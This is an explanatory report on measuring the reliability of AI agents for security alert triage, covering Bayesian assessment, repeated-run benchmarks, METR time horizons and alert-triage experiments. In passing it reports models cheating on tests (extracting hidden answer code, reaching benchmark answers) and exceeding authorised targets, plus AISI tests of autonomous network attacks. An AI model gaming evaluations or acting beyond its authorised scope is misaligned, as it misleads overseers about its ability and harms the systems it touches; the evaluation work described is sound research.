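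The team saves time by assuming how often a bad agent would miss attacks. If the worse possibility is a miss rate of 1.5% instead of 5%, the same 60 attacks raise the probability of the better rate only to 70%. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example, in which an observer wants to believe that a system has a median time to failure of a million hours after testing it for only a thousand. In the solutions they calculated, the observer had to be almost that confident before the test.

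Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior distribution that fits those beliefs, and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure. The method makes prior evidence safer to use, but it offers little to a team with only vague beliefs about its agent.

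Reliability-growth models instead use the history of repairs. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the fault and continue, and the models predict the time to the next failure from the lengthening gaps between failures. Further testing improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total test time rose nearly twelvefold.

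Most of these models also assume that a repair works and breaks nothing else. That is doubtful even for ordinary software, and more so for a language model, where a sentence added to the instructions to correct the verdict on one kind of alert can change the verdict on others. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of failures in one agent system in production. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident but stopped 87% of incidents from recurring. This is only one system, but the result suggests that repairs are better at preventing known failures than at lowering the rate of unknown ones.

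Old evidence would be most valuable if it still applied after a change of model. Littlewood and Strigini show that a run of good products is weak evidence about the next one. If a supplier's last $n$ versions all met the requirement and the buyer had no earlier opinion, the probability that the next version meets it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five good versions that is 6/7, so the sixth has a one-in-seven chance of falling short. They consider even this optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

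A stronger argument needs evidence that the new version is no worse than the old. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) cites work from 2020 that uses such evidence to make a conservative claim about the new version. A SOC team could replay attacks through both versions and count those that only the new one missed. If it finds none in 600 independent attacks, the zero-failure rule puts the share of newly missed attacks below 0.5%. Together with a miss rate below 1% for the old version, this supports a miss rate below 1.5% for the new one, with at least 90% confidence that the 1% and 0.5% limits both hold. The replayed attacks still have to include the kinds on which the two versions differ.

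### Claims that expire

Pan and colleagues base their framework on the view that a reliability claim means nothing without a failure definition, a set of operating conditions and documented evidence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) had already argued that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit.

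The definition of failure for an agent has to cover how the agent works as well as its answers. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action, a privacy breach or invalid reasoning as a failure, even if the task succeeds or the answer is correct. They count it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that its evidence is incomplete and passes the case to a person. A SOC would need to limit this allowance, because an agent that escalated every alert would never fail by this definition but would save analysts no work.

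The evidence is valid only while the operating conditions, including the expected users, inputs, tools and attackers, stay materially the same. Pan and colleagues want organisations to record every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. They also treat a system's changes to itself as repairs, each of which needs a version number and independent testing. These requirements are stricter than most software practice, but they follow from the statistics, because trials on the old configuration may be poor evidence about the new one. It is difficult to decide which changes are material, but a SOC that restarted its count after every update to a list of known attackers' addresses would never reach 300 trials.

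Incident reports can't establish a failure rate without a count of the opportunities to fail, which reliability engineers call exposure. Three reports of an agent isolating the wrong server mean a failure rate of 1% if it has isolated 300 servers, and 0.001% if it has isolated 300,000. Pan and colleagues lack this count, so they use incident reports to classify causes and refuse to calculate rates from them. A reported rate of zero also needs a count behind it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a developer's "0%" can't be taken as an exact count of zero unless the developer gives the number of trials and how it rounds.

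Records from driverless cars show how much a comparison of failures depends on exposure, which here means miles driven. California requires companies to report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, and Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had more disengagements than Zoox, 224 compared with 58, but a lower rate, 0.083 per thousand miles compared with 0.593, because its cars drove much further.

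The mileage was also enough to test for improvement. The disengagement rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% a month at Pony AI. Waymo's appeared to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than chance alone would explain, and the decline was indistinguishable from no change once the analysis allowed for this. Disengagement counts also miss dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupted, a gap that SOC analysts would recognise.

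The same analysis would work for agents, with tool calls or hours of work in place of miles. Pan and colleagues report that no public collection yet records failures in the field together with the agents' exposure, versions and operating conditions.

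## Repeated-run tests of agents, and the trend across model generations

Until such a collection exists, most public evidence on agent reliability comes from controlled tests in which researchers run the same tasks several times. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran such tests on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

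### Five runs, reworded requests and broken tools

The team used two sets of tasks. GAIA's 165 questions require a general assistant to search the web, work with files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

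Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. In further runs, the team reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed field names and date formats. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether they had broken rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity.

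To score outcome consistency, the team calculates the share $p$ of each task's runs that succeed, scores the task as $(2p - 1)^2$, and averages the scores across tasks.

Four successes in five runs give $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and three give 0.04. Five successes give 1, but so do five failures, because the formula measures agreement between runs rather than correctness. With only five runs, the score also tends to be slightly too high. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

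A SOC should calculate this score separately for real attacks. Suppose an agent handles 9,990 harmless alerts correctly on every run but catches each of 10 attacks on only half of the runs. With enough runs, its consistency score is 0.999 across all 10,000 alerts but 0 across the attacks.

### Calibration and discrimination

A SOC that sends uncertain verdicts to analysts needs to know which ones are likely to be wrong. Calibration alone doesn't provide this. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the SOC choose which verdicts to check.

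Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues pair each success with each failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

For calibration, they sort answers into $B$ groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with its accuracy $\bar{y}_b$:

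$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in the group and $N$ the total. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is wrong, and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration score is only 0.69, because it is far too confident about its errors. Its discrimination is perfect, however, and a SOC that noticed the pattern could send everything below 85% to an analyst and catch every error.

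### What changed over 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily across the model generations, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and near zero on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, although they can't rule out other differences between the benchmarks. If they are right, agents should become reliable at sorting one familiar type of alert sooner than at open-ended investigations.

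Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Most agents handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but they varied much more in how they handled reworded requests. This is surprising because a reworded request seems like a smaller problem than a broken tool.

Consistency remained weak. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, and the computing time they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests this is because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs can differ more.

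Some of the smaller models' consistency may also come from repeatedly failing the same tasks. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, includes an agent with an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, which is higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents. The agent with the lowest consistency, 0.55, is right about half the time.

On the dashboard, discrimination also depends little on accuracy. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0% of tasks, but its discrimination score is 0.54, barely better than guessing. A SOC that used this agent's confidence to choose which verdicts to review would do only slightly better than choosing at random.

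The overall gains look small partly because of the scale. The overall score averages consistency, predictability (which combines calibration and discrimination) and robustness, and robustness was already near its maximum for many agents. Overall scores on the dashboard range from 0.69 to 0.87, so the best agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 58% smaller than the worst agent's. For accuracy, the best agent's shortfall is 76% smaller than the worst's. Reliability therefore still lags behind accuracy, but by less than the flat trend line suggests.

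As of 25 November 2026, the dashboard had no model newer than those in the paper, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, broke the pattern. The team corrected two problems. An earlier consistency formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs had different outcomes, so four successes in five counted the same as three in five. Some agents had also been able to reach GAIA's answers, in a file or on websites that host copies of the test. After blocking this access, the team found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

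Neither benchmark contains security alerts, nobody was trying to deceive the agents, and the team tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, one task dropping from five successes to three lowers an agent's consistency by nearly 0.04, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. The study is better evidence that accuracy and reliability can change independently than of how any particular model would behave in a SOC.

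### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If a model always fails on the same tasks, engineers can find those tasks and give them to people, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. Researchers might still do better to concentrate on capability, since a model with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current models are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks.

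Under the consistency formula, an agent with average accuracy $a$ has a measured consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so agents that rarely make errors must also be consistent. But an average over all alerts can still hide poor handling of the few real attacks. Failing on the same tasks every time is also less reassuring in security than in customer service, because attackers can look for those tasks too.

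### Succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report the average success rate of single runs. All-of-k success is instead the probability that an agent succeeds on all $k$ runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, it equals $p^k$, so an agent with a 90% success rate succeeds on all eight of eight runs only 43% of the time. To have a 90% chance of succeeding on all eight, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of single runs.

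Repeated runs of one task are rarely independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of them.

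Developers have begun to publish all-of-k results. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that its new model correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet analysis test in all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt could be from 62.5%, if it always fails the other questions, to about 91%, if the questions are equally hard and the attempts are independent. Buyers need both figures because the gap between them shows how many failures are due to chance.

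### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model several times on each task, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

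*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since fallen to about four months.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. In a March analysis of its methods, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

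The two horizons have grown at almost the same rate over the years. This is compatible with Princeton's flat reliability scores, which measure something different. METR's results show that a new model fails less often than an old one on a task of a given length, while the Princeton scores show that the remaining failures are nearly as hard to predict as before. A SOC benefits from fewer failures even if it can't predict them, but it can't reduce its checking by much because it still doesn't know which verdicts to check.

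### How far away is 99%?

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Estimates at that level therefore depend on a theory of how agents fail.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, failure at any step ruins the whole, and the risk is the same for each minute of work a human would need. This is a constant hazard rate, the rule that governs radioactive decay. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

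$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}},$$

and the longest task that an agent completes with probability $p$ is

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

For 99% success, the formula gives a horizon 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon. A model with an even chance of completing a 12-hour task could be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. Its 99% horizon would reach 12 hours after about six doublings, which take about two years at four months per doubling. For 99.9% success, the ratio is 1/693, so reaching 12 hours would take more than nine doublings, or about three years.

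Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this theory predicts. The theory puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, which is 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly four hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured 15 minutes and a little over one hour, respectively.

Part of this shortfall may come from METR's method. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the fitted curve flattens to fit these failures, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons is then closer to Ord's but still below it. A SOC can't disregard failures on easy tasks, though, because much of its work consists of short tasks.

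Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the risk change during a task:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's constant hazard. When $k$ is lower, agents are most likely to fail early in a task and become less likely to fail the longer they last. Hamilton found a $k$ below 1 for every model. This result persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He put the typical $k$ for models at about 0.6 and observed that it had changed little as they improved.

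A lower $k$ raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon but lowers it on shorter tasks, the only ones where high reliability is possible. The table compares the two assumptions, with the horizon doubling every four months and $k$ unchanged.

| Success rate required | Fraction of the 50% horizon, constant hazard | Time to close the gap | Fraction of the 50% horizon, $k = 0.6$ | Time to close the gap |
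|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 7 months | 1/7 | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 11 months | 1/23 | 18 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 2 years | about 1/1,200 | 3.4 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.1 years | about 1/54,000 | 5.2 years |

With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would fail on 0.9% of alerts that take an analyst half an hour. With $k$ at 0.6, it would fail on 4.9%.

The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton's curve fits about as well as METR's, but Ord calculates that its 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long. He calls horizons at that success rate "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

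Agents' success rates might also have a ceiling. METR tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, because research suggests that people fail at even trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. If agents had such a ceiling, they couldn't reach 99.9% success on even the shortest tasks, and a longer 50% horizon wouldn't change that unless the ceiling also rose.

### Horizons and complete attacks in cyber tests

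The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons on cyber tasks alone, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses an 80% success rate. With each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reach that rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were then well above that trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer tell where their reliability would begin to fall. Only six of the test tasks last eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

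AISI also tests whether models can carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In the May results, GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer version also finished the attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

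Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two models. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 26% to 88% for six successes in ten attempts, and 7% to 65% for three. If both models had the same success rate of about 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the share of attempts finished from 30% to 60%.

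A criminal who can try again after each failure needs only one success, while a defender has to stop every attempt. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, the criminal has a 94% chance of at least one success in three independent tries. But a military unit on a covert operation may get only one attempt, because a failure can expose it. AISI's networks had no active defences, and the models started with access to them, so the results don't show how often an attack on a defended network would succeed or how often a failed attempt would raise an alarm.

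### Measurements since September 2026

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until the autumn. METR (2026) reported in January that the set contained 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more and none took longer than 30 hours. By May, the best models were too capable for these tasks to measure reliably.

How testers count rule-breaking can also change the result. In its June summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the model's horizon depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat. METR detected these attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. For a security team, that is a failure to stay in scope, even if the answer is correct.

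This kind of failure may respond quickly to training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and the 0% is hard to interpret without the number of trials. But the drop suggests some parts of reliability can improve much faster than consistency has.

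On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), relying partly on a report by The Information, writes that METR added longer tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the hazard is constant, that would shorten the two-year wait for 99% reliability to 22 months. He also reports that every model fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

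Progress on real work may be slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these trends with OpenAI's figures on its internal research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Benchmark tasks tend to have clear instructions and answers that software can check. Real work is messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A SOC investigation, where the evidence is incomplete and the right answer may never become known, is probably closer to the tasks in OpenAI's data, so a team that plans around a doubling every four months could wait considerably longer than the table suggests.

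## Experiments on alert triage and investigation

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test made up entirely of security alerts, which the Princeton tests lacked. It replays four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, a working monitoring system whose detection rules raise the alerts. An agent receives one alert at a time and decides what to search for before closing or escalating it. The logs come from a public collection in which researchers had labelled the events that belong to attacks, so the team knew the right answer for each alert and could hide it from the agents.

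The main test has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The intruder ran tools that guess the addresses of hidden web pages and look for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. A few alerts come from later steps, in which the intruder looked for other services and gained administrator rights.

### Five standard approaches

The team tried five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. In the simplest, the agent reads the alert, runs up to three searches and gives a verdict. In ReAct, the agent chooses each search after seeing the result of the previous one. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. In Self-Refine, the agent criticises and revises its verdict, while in Chain-of-Verification it writes checking questions, answers them and then revises the verdict.

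The simplest approach did best but still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%). Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens and missed 70.2%. To find out why, the team read the records of all 6,235 investigations and identified three patterns.

Agents tended to close an alert when their searches found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But a search can also find nothing because the agent searched for the wrong hour or name. After finding no records, agents across the five approaches correctly closed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly closed 211 attack alerts. Attacks made up 18% of these closures, the same as their share of the whole test, so an empty search was no evidence that an alert was harmless.

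Empty searches can't fully explain the 602 missed attacks, since 391 of them were missed after a search had returned something. The link between empty searches and missed attacks may also be partly indirect, because an alert that leaves few traces is harder to judge in any case.

Second, self-review did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. In 74 of those changes, it had found no new record and had only reinterpreted what it had already read. Its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 wrong, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

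Finally, the agents investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though an analyst may never see a closed alert. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

### AIDA's investigator, challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. An investigator makes up to five searches, then must give a verdict and cite the records that support it. A challenger sees the verdict and the records, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing evidence. A separate judge then decides the case or asks for another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds. The judge can escalate an alert only if there is concrete evidence of an attack, and can close it only if there is evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was complete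 enough to justify closing it.

In one example, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The investigator called this an attack with 95% confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person. The challenger pointed out that there were no failed logins and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same pattern. The judge correctly closed the alert.

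AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 18.0% for a perfect agent. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

### What the 3.1% rests on

Seven misses in 225 alerts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 6.3% for the miss rate if the alerts were independent. But 220 of them come from two rules that fire when a web server returns an error, so they are far from independent.

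Neither of these rules fired on anything harmless, so a filter that escalated every alert from the two rules and closed all the others would have beaten AIDA on this test (see the last row of the table).

| Way of sorting the 1,247 alerts | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest standard approach | 91 | 1 |
| Majority vote of three runs | 122 | 3 |
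| Escalate if any of the five standard approaches does | 26 | 143 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 |
| Escalate everything from the two web rules | 5 | 0 |

This filter shows that the test mostly measures whether an agent recognises a web scan. Nobody could have chosen the filter without seeing the answers, and it would do badly on a network where broken links cause the same errors. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 scanning alerts but only one of the other five. It missed one of the two alerts in which the intruder gained administrator rights. A SOC would care much more about that alert than about another scan. Five alerts are too few to estimate how often AIDA catches these later steps.

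The team also ran AIDA on a second set of logs with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It missed one of about 20 attack alerts, but in a sample this small, the true miss rate could be above 20%. These logs come from the same collection as the first set, so the result is weak evidence of how AIDA would perform on other companies' networks.

A smaller test on 300 alerts gives some idea of what each part of AIDA contributes. The investigator alone caught 50 of the 54 attacks, as many as the complete system. In the main test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time removing a false alarm, so it never caught an attack the investigator had missed. With GPT-4.1, it also never triggered a second round of searches.

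AIDA's low miss rate therefore seems to come mainly from the investigator, whose instructions go beyond a plain request to triage an alert. The team told it that a missed attack is the worse error, that it must try other searches when one finds nothing, and that in scanning attacks the alert itself is often the only evidence. This last point applies to nearly all the attack alerts in the main test, and the team had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. The five standard approaches did not get these instructions, which may explain much of the gap between 40.4% and 3.1%.

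The challenger and the judge can still be worth their cost because they remove false alarms. The judge removed 31, or 3% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, the SOC in the earlier example, with 9,990 harmless alerts a day, would avoid about 300 false alarms a day, or 150 hours of analysts' time, for roughly $900 a day in extra model fees.

Even so, most of the alerts AIDA escalated there would be harmless. In the test, 95% of escalated alerts were real attacks, because attacks made up 18% of the workload. With 10 attacks among 10,000 daily alerts and the same two error rates, AIDA would escalate about 127 alerts a day, and only 8% of them would be attacks.

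### Prepared searches for small models

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov tested a simpler structure at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They gave four small models an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", along with a summary of half an hour of network events. During that half hour, an intruder was scanning a web server and guessing passwords. Each model judged the case 100 times, and none of the 400 verdicts was "malicious".

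In the second version, the model first chose up to four searches from a prepared list, and it could add one of its own. It also had to search the text logs for keywords. Software checked that each database search only read data, stayed within the time window and returned no more than five rows. The model then summarised the results in one step and gave a verdict or asked for one more round in another. The average share of correct verdicts on the attack rose from 0% to 93%.

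Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributed the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model. The experiment can't show that, because the two versions also received different evidence. The clearest sign of the attack was 286 failed logins to one account. The first version received only the network summary, not the login records, so its answer of "uncertain" was arguably right.

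Two of the four models gave that answer in at least 99 of 100 runs, and the study counted it as wrong. For a SOC that sends uncertain cases to an analyst, the more important figure is the share of runs in which a model called the attack harmless, which fell from 34% to just under 2%. This is still a large improvement, but it came mostly from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

The structure also told the models what to look for. The instructions listed repeated login failures and scanning as signs of trouble, and the attack consisted mostly of these. Prepared searches are useful because they draw on what experts already know about attacks, but a test on a familiar attack can't show how well they would work on an unfamiliar one.

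On harmless activity, only 2 of 400 verdicts were false alarms, but GPT-5-mini, which caught the attack every time, labeled all 100 harmless runs uncertain. An agent like that would save analysts no work. The study also used only one attack and one harmless period, so its 100 runs measure consistency on a single case and count as one trial under the zero-failure rule.

### The same file, ten times

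Tsegai and colleagues ran each approach once per alert, so their results don't show whether an agent would reach the same verdict again. Choi (2026) measured this in *MARS* for a related task, deciding from a program's contents, without running it, whether it is malware. Three models examined 59 Windows and Linux programs ten times each, at a temperature of 0.1, and could call a program benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown.

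The share of programs that received the same label in all ten runs ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%, depending on the model, the type of program and the method. Agreement was lower on malware than on harmless programs in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and method, a difference that an overall consistency score would not show.

Much of the variation was between "suspicious" and "malicious". When the models gave their verdicts directly, they were consistent across all ten runs on whether to raise an alert for 70% to 100% of programs. The difference between the two labels matters little to a SOC that sends files with either label to an analyst. But if its agent is allowed to isolate a computer when a file is labelled "malicious", the same file could cause an outage on one run and not on the next.

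Comparing only two runs misses most of the inconsistency in labels. In a separate two-run comparison on malware, GLM-5.2 gave 84% of files the same exact label both times. Over ten runs, it gave only 15 of 29 malware samples the same label every time.

Choi also tested whether a more structured method would help. The model lists claims about a program, such as that it can hide from analysts, and gives each a category and a severity. A fixed formula then turns the claims into a score and a verdict. On the full set of 1,195 programs, this method was less accurate than a direct verdict for all six models tested, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. It also wasn't more consistent between runs, because the model's claims varied and the formula's results varied with them. When Choi removed some telltale fields from the evidence, detection of malware fell by 29 points with the formula and 10 points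 with direct verdicts.

The formula probably loses information by forcing everything into eleven categories with preset weights. AIDA and the Oslo workflow instead use structure to make the model look at more evidence, and they leave the final judgment to the model. The formula is useful for audits, however, because it let Choi recompute all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including those from two models that their provider had since withdrawn.

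As with ALERT-BENCH, a much simpler method did well on this test. A small classifier given only five surface properties, such as the processor a program was built for and whether it was signed, scored 93.6% on the Windows programs, while the six models averaged 92.4% with direct verdicts. Both figures average the results on malware and on harmless programs. In this collection, 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malware, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones. A SOC that tests an agent on its own alerts should also try a simple filter on them. If the filter does nearly as well, the test is weak evidence of the agent's ability to investigate.

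### What other security benchmarks measure

Other benchmarks cover different parts of a security analyst's work, and a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on another. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests investigation. The researchers staged eight attacks on a fictional company's network and collected the records in 57 database tables. The agent starts from one alert and must find a specific fact about another part of the attack, such as which account the intruder used next. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer earns partial credit if it contains facts found along the way.

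Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score in the published ExCyTIn-Bench results, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4.1, which missed so many attacks in ALERT-BENCH, scored 0.338. Newer models are evidently much better at searching logs, so the five standard approaches might miss fewer attacks if they used one. But every question in ExCyTIn-Bench concerns a real attack, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can recognise a harmless alert.

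*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) covers both triage and investigation. Its benchmark, SIABench, has 229 questions about 25 incidents, and 135 alerts to triage, some real and some false. SIABench gives the agent the relevant file, such as a recording of network traffic, whereas in ALERT-BENCH the agent has to find its own evidence. An agent that tends to give up after an empty search could therefore do better on SIABench than in a SOC. The team tested 11 models and found that recent ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did significantly better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, but still had much room for improvement.

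Most of the incidents came from training websites with published solutions, which a model might have memorised. The team reworded the descriptions, renamed the files and removed hints from the questions. It also checked its findings on exercises released after the models' training data ended.

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) is least like daily triage because the model doesn't have to search for anything or decide whether an alert deserves attention. It tests models with multiple-choice questions about reports of what malware did in a test environment and about published accounts of attackers' methods. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), one of its two scores counts an answer as correct only if the model picks all the correct options and no others.

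Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, scores what an agent did as well as what it wrote. Its test includes a file that a lookup service always reports as malicious. An agent that gives the right verdict without calling the service scores at most 6 out of 10, because it was guessing. Elastic counts crashes and timeouts separately from answer quality. It found that model rankings change with the task, so a buyer should test an agent on the job it will do.

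### When extra checkers share errors

A common way to make an unreliable component more reliable is to use several and take a vote. If three checkers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses an attack only when at least two of them do:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%.$$

Shared errors remove much of this benefit. Suppose that half of each checker's misses are attacks that all three miss, and that the rest are independent. The vote then misses 5.8% of attacks, and adding more checkers of the same kind could never reduce that below 5%.

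Voting also works only if the checkers are usually right. The three-run vote in ALERT-BENCH missed 54.2% of attacks. Three independent checkers that each missed about half of the attacks would also miss about half by majority vote, so this result doesn't prove that the runs shared their errors.

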